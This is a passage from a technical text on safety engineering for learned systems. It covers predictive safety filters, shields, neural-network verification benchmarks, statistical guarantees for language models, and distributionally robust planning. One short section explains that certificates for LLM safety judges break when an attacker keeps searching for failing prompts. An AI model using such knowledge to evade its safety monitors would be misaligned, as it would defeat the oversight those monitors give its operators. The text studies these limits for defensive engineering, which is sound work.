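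These tests are good evidence that the method can work on a fast, complicated machine, but weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the 14 scenarios had been independent random trials, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above 19%, at 95% confidence. An AI pilot might also test the filter in ways a human would not think of. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

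### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans a whole sequence of commands instead of relying on one fixed manoeuvre. At each step it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = F(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in X,\;\; u_i \in U,\;\; x_N \in X_f.$$

$F$ is the model of the system, $X$ contains the states within the limits, and $N$ is the number of steps planned. The filter applies only the first command, then measures the new state and plans again.

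The *terminal set* $X_f$ keeps the plan from ending in a state where a later violation is unavoidable. Suppose the car is 35 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and the filter plans one second ahead. A plan without braking ends 15 metres from the obstacle without a collision, so a filter that checked only $X$ would accept it. If $X_f$ requires the car to have its full stopping distance left, which is more than 15 metres at this speed, the filter rejects the plan.

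The terminal set also makes the next problem solvable, because the filter can follow the rest of the old plan and then add a command that keeps the car in $X_f$. This assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly, so in practice designers tighten the limits to leave room for prediction errors.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) uses a program without a terminal set. In the paper's parking simulation, the car can cut its speed to zero within a tenth of a second, so it can stop almost anywhere. The same program could not protect the car in the braking example.

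Jun and Joa's results show how a safe system can still get stuck. The learned policy proposes paths to four parking spaces, and an ordinary filter follows the path with the highest weight. In 50 runs, a wall blocked the preferred side. With a two-second plan, the ordinary filter avoided the wall but never reached a parking space. It succeeded in all 50 runs without the wall. Jun and Joa's filter considers all four paths together, and it reached a space without a collision in 99 of the 100 runs. An engineer therefore has to measure how often a filtered system completes its task as well as how often it crashes.

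### Shields for discrete states

For systems with a finite number of states, a *shield* can work out in advance which actions are safe. Consider a warehouse robot that moves along a row of cells towards a wall, at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it may change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves that many cells. A designer builds the shield as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the robot has hit the wall.
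2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.
4. During operation, block every action that could lead to a marked state.

A robot with no free cell ahead and a speed of 2 must move at least one cell and hit the wall, so the designer marks that state in the first round. If the robot has two free cells ahead and keeps a speed of 2, it ends up right in front of the wall. A check for collisions would allow this move, but the shield blocks it because the new state is marked. The robot has to slow down to 1.

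The unmarked states form the largest control invariant set that contains no collision. The shield blocks an action if any of its possible outcomes is a marked state. This can make the robot very cautious, so some shields instead limit the probability of reaching a marked state.

The main difficulty is the number of states. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion combinations. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* performs the same backward calculation for continuous states and has the same problem. According to Wabersich and colleagues, it is practical only with fewer than six state variables.

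| Method | What the designer needs | Work at each step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A function $h$ that respects the command limits | A small quadratic program | A valid $h$ can be hard to find |
| Backup manoeuvre | A model, a manoeuvre and a small safe set | A simulation, sometimes with a quadratic program | It is only as permissive as the manoeuvre |
| Predictive filter | A model, tightened limits and a terminal set | A complete planning problem | Long computing times |
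| Shield | A finite model with all possible outcomes | A table lookup | The table grows exponentially |

All four guarantees depend on a model of how the system moves. A barrier function suits a fast machine with a few well-understood limits, such as the motor drive. A predictive filter makes more sense when there is time to plan and a single backup manoeuvre would be too restrictive.

### Limits that hold only on average

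A *Markov decision process* is a model of decisions over time in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a limit on some cost. In its standard form, it looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le C.$$

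Here $r_t$ is the reward, $c_t$ the cost, $C$ the cost budget, and $\gamma$ a factor that gives later steps less weight. The constraint limits the *expected* total cost, so a single run can exceed the budget.

Suppose a delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 when it collides, which ends the trip, and the budget is 0.01 per trip. If we ignore $\gamma$, the policy can cause one collision in every 100 trips and still satisfy the constraint.

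If the budget is zero and costs are never negative, the constraint rules out collisions with probability 1. But a learning algorithm normally estimates the average cost from a limited number of runs, and it may exceed the budget while it learns. If the model is known and finite, the problem becomes a linear program. For larger models, algorithms usually turn the cost into a penalty and raise that penalty whenever the average cost is over budget.

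An average limit suits quantities that add up, such as energy use or wear. For collisions, a designer can put a shield around the policy and use the average limit only for the other quantities.

### When the system does not know its state

A filter calculates the margin from measurements, which contain errors. Suppose the car's distance reading may be wrong by up to 2 metres and its speed reading by up to 1 metre per second. In the worst case, the obstacle is 38 metres away and the car is moving at 21 metres per second. The margin is then 1.25 metres instead of 6.7. With $\alpha = 1$, a filter that allows for these errors has to brake at 5.6 metres per second squared instead of 4.

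This calculation needs an upper bound on the error, which is hard to obtain when a neural network estimates the state from camera images. The same image may also fit several true states. Huriot and colleagues therefore adjust a learned filter while it runs. A network predicts how safe the proposed action is, and after each step, the filter compares this prediction with an updated value. If the predictions have overestimated safety too often, the filter switches to its backup policy earlier. In two simulated driving tasks, this method led to fewer safety violations than using a fixed threshold.

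The guarantee again concerns a long-run average. If the target error rate and its starting value are both 5%, and the filter adjusts the rate with a step size of 0.05, the theorem limits wrong predictions to 15% over 200 steps and 6% over 2,000. All the wrong predictions could still occur in one dangerous minute. Predictions are also judged against the network's own later estimate of safety, which may be wrong too, and the backup policy has not been proven safe. For these reasons, Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee.

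### When a safety filter makes something else unsafe

A filter can enforce its own condition perfectly while a quantity outside that condition grows without limit. A simplified cooling system shows how. Let $z$ be the excess temperature of a machine and $x$ the coolant flow above its normal level, in suitable units:

$$\dot z = z - x, \qquad \dot x = u.$$

The temperature $z$ rises unless extra coolant flow $x$ brings it down. The controller $u = 4z - 3x$ always returns both quantities to zero. A designer then adds a filter that keeps $x$ at or below 1 to protect the pump. If $z$ is 2 when the flow reaches this limit, the temperature keeps rising, and three seconds later $z$ is about 21. The machine has overheated even though the filter kept the pump within its limit.

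Choi and colleagues describe this as a failure of the *internal dynamics*, the part of the system that the barrier function doesn't control. For linear systems with one command, they can guarantee that the whole state stays bounded only if the internal dynamics are stable by themselves. In the example, the internal dynamics are unstable because $z$ grows when $x$ is zero.

The F-16 tests showed a milder sign of the same difficulty. The filter's model left out changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

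A filter can also create a new resting point. In the cooling system, this happens at $z = 1$ and $x = 1$, where the maximum flow balances the heating. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) shows how to calculate whether such points exist for a linear system with one linear limit. It also gives conditions under which the filtered system always returns to its target, and a method for designing the original controller to meet them. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to several limits. Mestres and colleagues still consider a full account of these effects in nonlinear systems an open problem.

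Adding a stability condition to the quadratic program may not solve the problem, because it can conflict with the safety condition. Designers then usually relax the stability condition, and the original problem returns. In the cooling example, once $z$ exceeds 1, no controller can lower the temperature without breaking the pump's limit. The designer therefore has to include the temperature in the safe set and increase the flow before $z$ reaches 1, or install a larger pump.

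## Proving properties of a neural network

A safety filter corrects a network's commands but shows nothing about the network itself. Sometimes engineers can prove that a network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a stated range. To do so, they search for a counterexample. Let $f$ be the network, $X$ the set of permitted inputs, and $v$ a function that is positive exactly when an output breaks the rule. The search solves

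$$\max_{x \in X}\; v(f(x)).$$

If the maximum is zero or less, the rule holds for every input in $X$, including untested ones. If it is positive, the input that produces it is a counterexample, which engineers can confirm by running it through the network.

### Writing a network as a mixed-integer program

Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The weighted sums are already linear constraints. For a unit with input $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and output $a$, the encoding adds a binary variable $\delta$:

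$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge z, \quad a \le u\,\delta, \quad a \le z - l(1-\delta), \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

When $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $a = z$, so the unit is on. When $\delta = 0$, the first and third constraints force $a = 0$, so it is off. A unit whose input can't change sign needs no binary variable.

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

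$$y = \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{relu}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Suppose the rule is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The test that needs the least computation passes ranges of values through the network step by step. The differences $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ each lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1, and their sum $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the rule because the test treats the two units as independent, although the two differences can't both be positive.

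A *linear relaxation* keeps the constraints above but lets $\delta$ take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating $\delta$ leaves the upper limit $a \le u(z-l)/(u-l)$, which is $(z+1)/2$ for both units. Adding the two limits gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

This proves the rule without any binary variables. The exact mixed-integer program also gives 1, which the network reaches at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

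The relaxation isn't always exact. A small change to the network makes it loose:

| Output | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{relu}(x_1-x_2) + \text{relu}(x_2-x_1)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $\text{relu}(x_1+x_2-1) + \text{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

If the rule for the second network is $y \le 1.2$, the relaxation can't prove it. The relaxation reaches 1.5 at (1, 0.5), but the real network outputs only 1 there, so this is no counterexample either. *Branch-and-bound* settles the matter by splitting the problem into cases:

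1. If the first unit is off, the relaxation gives a bound of 1, and this case needs no further work.
2. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 1.5, so the search splits this case on the second unit.
3. If both units are on, $y = 2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1.
4. If only the first is on, $y = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is also at most 1.

The rule therefore holds. Splitting can also tighten interval bounds. In the first network, once the search fixes which input is larger, one unit is off and the interval bound falls to 1.

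A network with 300 ReLU units has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, on-off patterns. A verifier can finish only if its bounds rule out nearly all of these patterns in large groups.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The historical test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks, each with about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

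Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One forbids the network from preferring "clear of conflict" when an aircraft directly ahead is flying towards the drone. To check the properties, *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could. The solver works on the linear constraints first and splits a ReLU unit into cases only when it has to, which often lets it ignore many units, as *DeepSafe* (2017) explains.

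The original calculations took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per question, often in only a few seconds. Modern graphics processors account for part of the speedup.

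The checks produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the networks failed about a quarter of them. Regulators accepted a different design. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the ACAS X family looks up its advisories in an optimised table of numbers. Researchers explored neural networks as a way to compress that table.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

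*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds calculated on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8.

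These are the winner's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Power-flow models | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |

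A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its properties allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves few units undecided. The transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters, but their properties allow every colour value to change by 1/255, and their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU units.

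The power-flow models resemble the dispatch networks described earlier. The verifier checks whether a model's predicted plan stays within a tolerance of the grid's constraints when demand varies around a known case. The variations don't exactly match physical laws, so the 62 proofs do not yet apply to a real grid.

A tool called ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. Those extra proofs may be correct, but the competition can't confirm them. It only penalises a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the cases where a standard attack finds one. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check.

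A new specification format also widens the range of properties to include ones that compare several runs of the same network. For a warehouse, such a property might require that a larger backlog never leads to a smaller order.

### What a proof leaves out

#### The closed loop

Most of these proofs cover a single calculation by the network, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and how the pilots respond to them. A proof that each advisory is sensible therefore does not rule out a collision. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instead of the conflicting advice from TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X.

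Some benchmarks do include the control loop. In one, a verifier checks whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, and α,β-CROWN produced 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the model of the quadrotor's motion is itself a small neural network that approximates the real dynamics. The proofs apply to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the error of that approximation.

#### The harm

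The ACAS X table contains situations in which a collision is imminent and the best action is to issue no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would help. These situations would violate a property that requires an advisory before every collision. Conversely, an image classifier can satisfy a property and still be wrong. A proof that its answer stays the same under tiny changes in brightness does not show that the answer is right, or that it would stay the same in heavy rain.

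Nobody can write the school-bus rule's condition, "this image contains a school bus with its signals on", as an inequality in pixel values, so a verifier has no complete rule to check.

#### Numerical error

Proofs usually treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. On the 2026 competition's 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so their answers must have conflicted on at least one question. Neither lost points. Under the rules, a counterexample that breaks the limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but doesn't refute another tool's proof, which is probably what happened here.

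Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as 1.49 instead of 1.5. The gap must exceed the rounding error on the hardware that will run the network. Engineers can also use a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### How far language models are from such proofs

Research on proofs for language models still centres on small ones such as GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so the paper checks one layer at a time.

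*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the whole of GPT-2. The researchers allow small changes to the *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents each piece of text inside the model. These changes are typically 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other piece of text, so the permitted range contains no sentence except the original. The calculation also relies on an error estimate from samples, which the researchers double for safety, so the result is good evidence but not a complete proof.

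*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves one behaviour at GPT-2 scale, the choice of a closing quotation mark, for a specified set of prompts. The proof applies to a mechanism the researchers built, not the one GPT-2 had learned.

Many desirable properties of neural networks are false, so even a faster verifier could not prove them. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) in 21% of cases. A perfect verifier would return those cases as counterexamples.

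Engineers can verify a small classifier that screens messages for a language model. One competition benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, including one that should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The property requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in a box around the embeddings of a sentence's paraphrases. The winning entry proved this in 418 cases and found counterexamples in 662. Many counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs do not cover the separate language model that turns sentences into embeddings.

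#### Statistical guarantees

For larger models, researchers offer statistical guarantees based on samples. *Lumos* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to draw prompts independently from a stated distribution, count the acceptable answers and calculate a confidence interval. If all 1,000 answers in a sample are acceptable, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0.37%. A service that receives a million requests a day from the same distribution could still have up to about 3,700 failures daily.

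*BEAVER* (2025) calculates firm bounds for each prompt on quantities such as the probability that a model reveals a leaked email address. The guarantee for the whole distribution of prompts is statistical, because the bounds cover only the sampled prompts.

These statistical guarantees depend on the distribution staying the same. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that judge the safety of another model's answers. Its certificate requires the other model's weights, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts to stay as they were during certification. An attacker changes that mix by continually looking for prompts that cause failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which also develops statistical certificates, warns against relying on them too heavily in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

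### Verify, enclose or replace

Before trying to verify a network, engineers should ask whether they need one. The ACAS Xu networks were meant to save memory by replacing a lookup table, but verifying them took years. Compressing the table with standard methods was another option. For the warehouse, a reorder rule with two numbers may cost slightly more than a learned policy, but a person can check it in an afternoon.

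Verification makes sense when a network has few inputs and engineers can write down the permitted range of inputs and the rule the outputs must follow. They can also train a network to make the proof easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One competition network trained this way classifies 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66%, a verifier can prove that the answer is right and stays right when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57% correctly, and a verifier can prove that 35% stay correct under changes of that size.

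If the rule concerns an action that a program can check directly, enclosing the network is usually easier. The repair layers for power dispatch restore the balance whatever the network proposes, so engineers can verify the repair code instead of the network. For a large language model that acts through tools, enclosure is currently the only one of the three options that sets firm limits while keeping the model.

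A filter doesn't help when its information about the road is wrong, and verification is of little use when nobody can write the rule in terms of pixels. Engineers then need a second sensor that fails for different reasons, or a car that slows down when its estimates are uncertain.

The first two options can be combined. Engineers can train a network of a few thousand parameters, small enough to verify, as a barrier function and use it to guard a much larger network. A 2026 benchmark tested 12 such learned safety functions for systems with two to six state variables. The winning verifier proved six valid and found counterexamples for the other six.

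## Planning against the worst plausible conditions

Even with verified parts and working filters, planners still have to decide how much stock to hold or how much reserve power to buy. The best choice depends on how likely different conditions are, which they usually estimate from past data. They can use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to look for a decision that keeps the expected loss low even if those estimates are wrong by up to a stated amount.

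### A game between a designer and an adversary

DRO treats planning as a game. The designer picks a policy $\theta$, and an adversary who knows the policy then picks the conditions. The adversary may be a real attacker, but more often it stands for bad luck or a change in the world. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) describes it as nature choosing the worst distribution in response to the decision. The designer solves

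$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(P_0)}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[C(\theta, x)\big].$$

The *nominal distribution* $P_0$ is estimated from data, and $C(\theta,x)$ is the policy's loss under conditions $x$. The *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{P}(P_0)$ contains every distribution the designer considers plausible. The *least-favourable distribution* is the one in that set that gives the policy its highest expected loss. If the set contains only $P_0$, the designer minimises expected loss under $P_0$. If it contains every possible distribution, the designer plans only for the scenario with the highest loss.

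Demand at the warehouse is 40 units on 70% of days, 70 units on 20% and 100 units on 10%. Suppose the warehouse restocks every morning, each leftover unit costs 1 dollar and each missing unit costs 2 dollars. The designer doesn't fully trust the percentages, so the adversary may shift up to 10 percentage points of probability between the three demand levels.

| Order | Cost if demand is 40 | If it is 70 | If it is 100 | Expected cost | Worst-case expected cost |
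|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 24 | 36 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 26 | 32 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 27 | 33 |

The least-favourable distribution depends on the decision. Against an order of 40, the adversary moves 10 percentage points of probability from a demand of 40 to a demand of 100. Against an order of 70, it takes them from a demand of 70 instead, because days with that demand cost nothing. An order of 60 has the lowest worst-case cost. It costs 2 dollars a day more than an order of 40 if the estimates are right, but 4 dollars a day less in the worst case.

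### Four kinds of ambiguity set

| Ambiguity set | What the designer specifies | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Moments | Summary figures, such as the mean and variance | Choose any distribution with those figures |
| Divergence | How far probabilities may differ from the estimates | Make bad scenarios more likely |
| Wasserstein | A budget for moving probability | Change the scenarios themselves |
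| Listed contingencies | A list of events | Choose the worst event on the list |

#### Moments

A moment set needs little data, but it can contain strange distributions. Demand in the example has a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of about 20. A distribution with a demand of 200 on 1.8% of days and about 49 on all the others would match both figures, yet it looks nothing like the warehouse's records.

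#### Divergences

A divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The simplest limit of this kind caps the factor by which the adversary may multiply any probability. Take the earlier policy with 100 equally likely scenarios, of which 95 cost 1, four cost 10 and one costs 200. With a cap of 20, the adversary can raise a scenario's probability from 1% to at most 20%, so it puts 20% on each of the five worst:

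$$0.2 \times (200 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) = 48.$$

This equals the CVaR of the worst 5% calculated earlier, so minimising CVaR is a form of DRO. A cap of 5 gives 12.75, and a cap of 100 gives 200, the worst single loss. The cautious policy, which has a loss of 4 in every scenario, is better once the cap exceeds about 1.28. A planner who thinks the bad scenarios could be 30% more likely than estimated should therefore prefer it.

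The warehouse example also uses a divergence, total variation. *Tractable Reformulations of Distributionally Robust Two-stage Stochastic Programs with ∞-Wasserstein Distance* (2019) cites a result by Jiang and Guan that rewrites problems of this type as a weighted average of CVaR and the worst single cost. For an order of 60, the worst cost of 80 has a weight of 10%, and the average over the worst 90% of cases, 26.67, has a weight of 90%. The weighted average is 32, as in the table.

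Reweighting cannot add a loss of 2,000 if no scenario contains one. But some divergences allow new scenarios, meaning ones that had zero probability. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) classifies divergences by whether they can "pop" such a scenario by giving it positive probability, or "suppress" a scenario by reducing its probability to zero.

#### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability:

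$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,|x-y|.$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan that pairs outcomes under $P$ with outcomes under $Q$. Raising demand from 100 to 120 on 10% of days has a transport cost of $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, the same as raising it by 2 units every day.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar two outcomes are, while a divergence treats demands of 101 and 1,000 as equally new if neither is in the data. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares the worst-case demand distributions that the two approaches produce. The Wasserstein distributions had plausible shapes, while one based on a divergence called Burg entropy had gaps between its possible values. The comparison relies on intuition about what a bad demand pattern should look like, so it doesn't show that using the Wasserstein distance always leads to better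 decisions.

A Wasserstein set may not lead to a more cautious decision. With a budget of 2 and no upper limit on demand, the adversary can add exactly 4 dollars to the expected cost of each order in the warehouse table, so the ranking doesn't change and 40 is still the best order.

#### Combinations and computation

Designers can also combine sets. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops approximations for mixtures of moment, divergence and Wasserstein sets, where the search for the worst distribution is otherwise very hard. For a single set, *duality* often replaces that search with a minimisation over a few extra variables, like the threshold in the CVaR formula. A later survey, also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), gives conditions under which the replacement is exact for divergence sets.

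### How far the adversary moves a scenario

Instead of a fixed budget, a designer can charge the adversary for movement. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, use a squared charge of strength $1/(2\gamma)$. For a scenario $x$ and a fixed policy with loss $\ell$, the adversary chooses the new scenario $v$ that solves

$$\max_v\; \ell(v) - \frac{1}{2\gamma}(v-x)^2.$$

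A larger $\gamma$ makes movement cheaper. If the loss is linear with slope $a$, one more unit of movement gains $a$ and costs an extra $(v-x)/\gamma$. The two are equal when

$$v = x + \gamma a.$$

Suppose every unit of demand costs 9 dollars and $\gamma = 2$. Each scenario then rises by 18 units, from 40, 70 and 100 to 58, 88 and 118, none of which was in the data. The loss rises by $9 \times 18 = 162$, and the penalty for the shift is $18^2/4 = 81$.

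With a linear loss, the adversary shifts every scenario by the same amount, but with a curved loss it moves extreme scenarios further. If the loss at demand $v$ is $0.1v^2$, the adversary moves a demand of $x$ to $x/(1-0.2\gamma)$, so a demand of 30 becomes 50 when $\gamma = 2$ and 150 when $\gamma = 4$. At $\gamma = 5$ there is no worst case, because the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty for moving demand, and the adversary can keep increasing it without limit.

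### Generating scenarios

Real scenarios contain many values, such as demand in 20 cities over 30 days. A *scenario generator* is a model that learns from data to produce new combinations of these values.

A *flow model* starts with a random draw from a simple distribution and moves it along a path given by a differential equation:

$$\frac{dX_t}{dt} = v(X_t, t).$$

A neural network supplies the velocity $v$, and the end of the path is the new scenario. The shift of 18 units above is a simple flow, with a velocity of 18 everywhere for one unit of time. In a common training method called *flow matching*, the network learns to predict velocities along lines between random draws and real scenarios. For a draw of 0.5 and a real demand of 70, the velocity is 69.5.

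The training procedure for a *diffusion model* adds noise to real scenarios in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse this process. To generate a scenario, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step. The standard version also adds some fresh randomness at each step.

Designers enforce constraints differently in flow and diffusion models. Suppose two generators must produce exactly 100 MW in total in every scenario. In a flow model, the designer can choose a starting point that satisfies this rule and require the two velocities to add up to zero, so that if one output rises by 3 MW, the other falls by 3 MW. To enforce a capacity limit, the designer must keep the velocity from pointing outwards at the limit. In a diffusion model, a random step might add 2 MW to one generator and 1 MW to the other, which breaks the 100 MW rule. Designers therefore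 steer the steps towards permitted scenarios, project the result of each step back onto the permitted set, or correct the final result.

#### Are flows easier to audit?

Dai and colleagues prefer flows because all the randomness is in the first draw. An auditor who has that draw and the solver settings can replay the whole path and calculate how unusual the scenario is.

But the advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a diffusion model can also replay its steps if the system saves the random numbers. Designers can also restrict its noise to changes that add up to zero, which keeps the generators in balance. Diffusion models also have a deterministic version, the *probability-flow* equation, which gives the same distribution of scenarios at every stage as the random version. The tutorial *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) describes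 how this version also allows the likelihood calculation.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge the deterministic version, but they say their preference is architectural and do not claim that one family of models is superior. They also concede that determinism does not guarantee safety. If the designer specifies the wrong invariants, a deterministic model can spread the error faster. The equation solver must also be accurate, because a path that stays within a curved limit in theory can cross it if the solver's steps are too large.

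An example in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues shows that practice can be far from feasibility by construction. It uses a flow to generate power-outage counts for ten counties. The flow can produce fractions and negative numbers, so the last step rounds each number and replaces negative values with zero. This fix is sensible, but flows should make such repairs after generation unnecessary.

### Generating the worst case

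Cheng and colleagues combine scenario generation with the game. Instead of choosing a distribution directly, the adversary chooses a *transport map* $T$, a rule that moves each scenario $x$ to a new point $T(x)$:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_T\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta, T(x)) - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

If the nominal distribution $P$ has a density, meaning that its probability is spread smoothly, this problem is equivalent to choosing the worst distribution directly.

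An older approach solves the adversary's problem completely before each small change to the policy. Cheng and colleagues let both sides improve together:

1. Start with the moved scenarios $v_i$ equal to the real ones $x_i$.
2. Move each $v_i$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss minus the charge.
3. Change the policy $\theta$ by a small step that lowers the average loss on the moved scenarios.
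4. Train a neural network to predict $v_i$ from $x_i$.
5. Repeat until the changes are small.

In formulas, steps 2 and 3 are

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \eta\Big[\partial_v \ell(\theta, v_i) - \frac{v_i - x_i}{\gamma}\Big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \partial_\theta \ell(\theta, v_i),$$

where $\eta$ and $\tau$ are step sizes and $m$ is the number of scenarios in use. In the linear example with a slope of 9, $\gamma = 2$ and $\eta = 0.4$, a scenario has moved 3.6 units after one round, 6.48 after two and 8.78 after three. The distance to the final shift of 18 falls by a fifth each time. The network in step 4 can then move new scenarios without solving the game again.

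#### What the convergence theorem requires

The theorem shows that the procedure reaches a point where all slopes are smaller than a chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance may take four times as many rounds. The theorem covers rounds in which both sides update simultaneously, but Cheng and colleagues expect it to extend to strictly alternating turns.

The main version needs three conditions:

- The loss is smooth, so its slope never changes abruptly.
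- For every scenario there is exactly one worst place to move it.
- The adversary's slope is close to zero only near that worst place, so its search cannot stall on a lower peak. Mathematicians call this the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

For a small $\gamma$, the penalty is strong enough to guarantee the last two conditions. For a large $\gamma$, which allows larger shifts, they have to be assumed, and stress testers often care about large shifts. Cheng and colleagues also prove a version in which the policy moves faster than the adversary. It requires the loss to be bowl-shaped in the policy, on average, for every map the procedure visits, which is hard to check in advance.

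Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that small changes to the policy no longer help much. A very different policy could still be better. The theorem also assumes the designer knows the full nominal distribution. It doesn't cover error from a limited sample or from the neural network that imitates the map.

The warehouse cost violates the first condition because its slope jumps where leftover stock turns into a shortage. A designer can smooth the cost at that point, but the theorem then applies to the smoothed cost rather than the original.

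#### The experiments

On 200 synthetic points in two dimensions, the procedure reached the same solution as the older approach with 751 slope calculations instead of 1,078. Cheng and colleagues then tested it on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 2,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, both standard image collections. It converged on both, and the trained network also produced altered versions of images that were not in its training data.

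Many of the digits gradually turned into other digits, which raises a classifier's loss but may also change the right answer. If a 4 has come to look like a 9 to everyone, a classifier that reads it as a 9 hasn't failed. Planners have the same problem with a generated storm or demand surge, so someone who knows the system has to judge whether it could happen.

### Later tests on real data

None of those experiments involves operating infrastructure. The 2026 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, which shares three of the four authors, comes closer, with two examples that use real data.

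The outage example covers ten counties around Atlanta from 2018 to 2024, with 245,472 observations at 15-minute intervals. The generated outages roughly matched the real counts in each county and the way counties lose power together. But the model treats each observation as independent, so it cannot show how a storm develops over several hours. It also reproduces ordinary conditions without searching for the worst ones, and no planning decision depends on its output.

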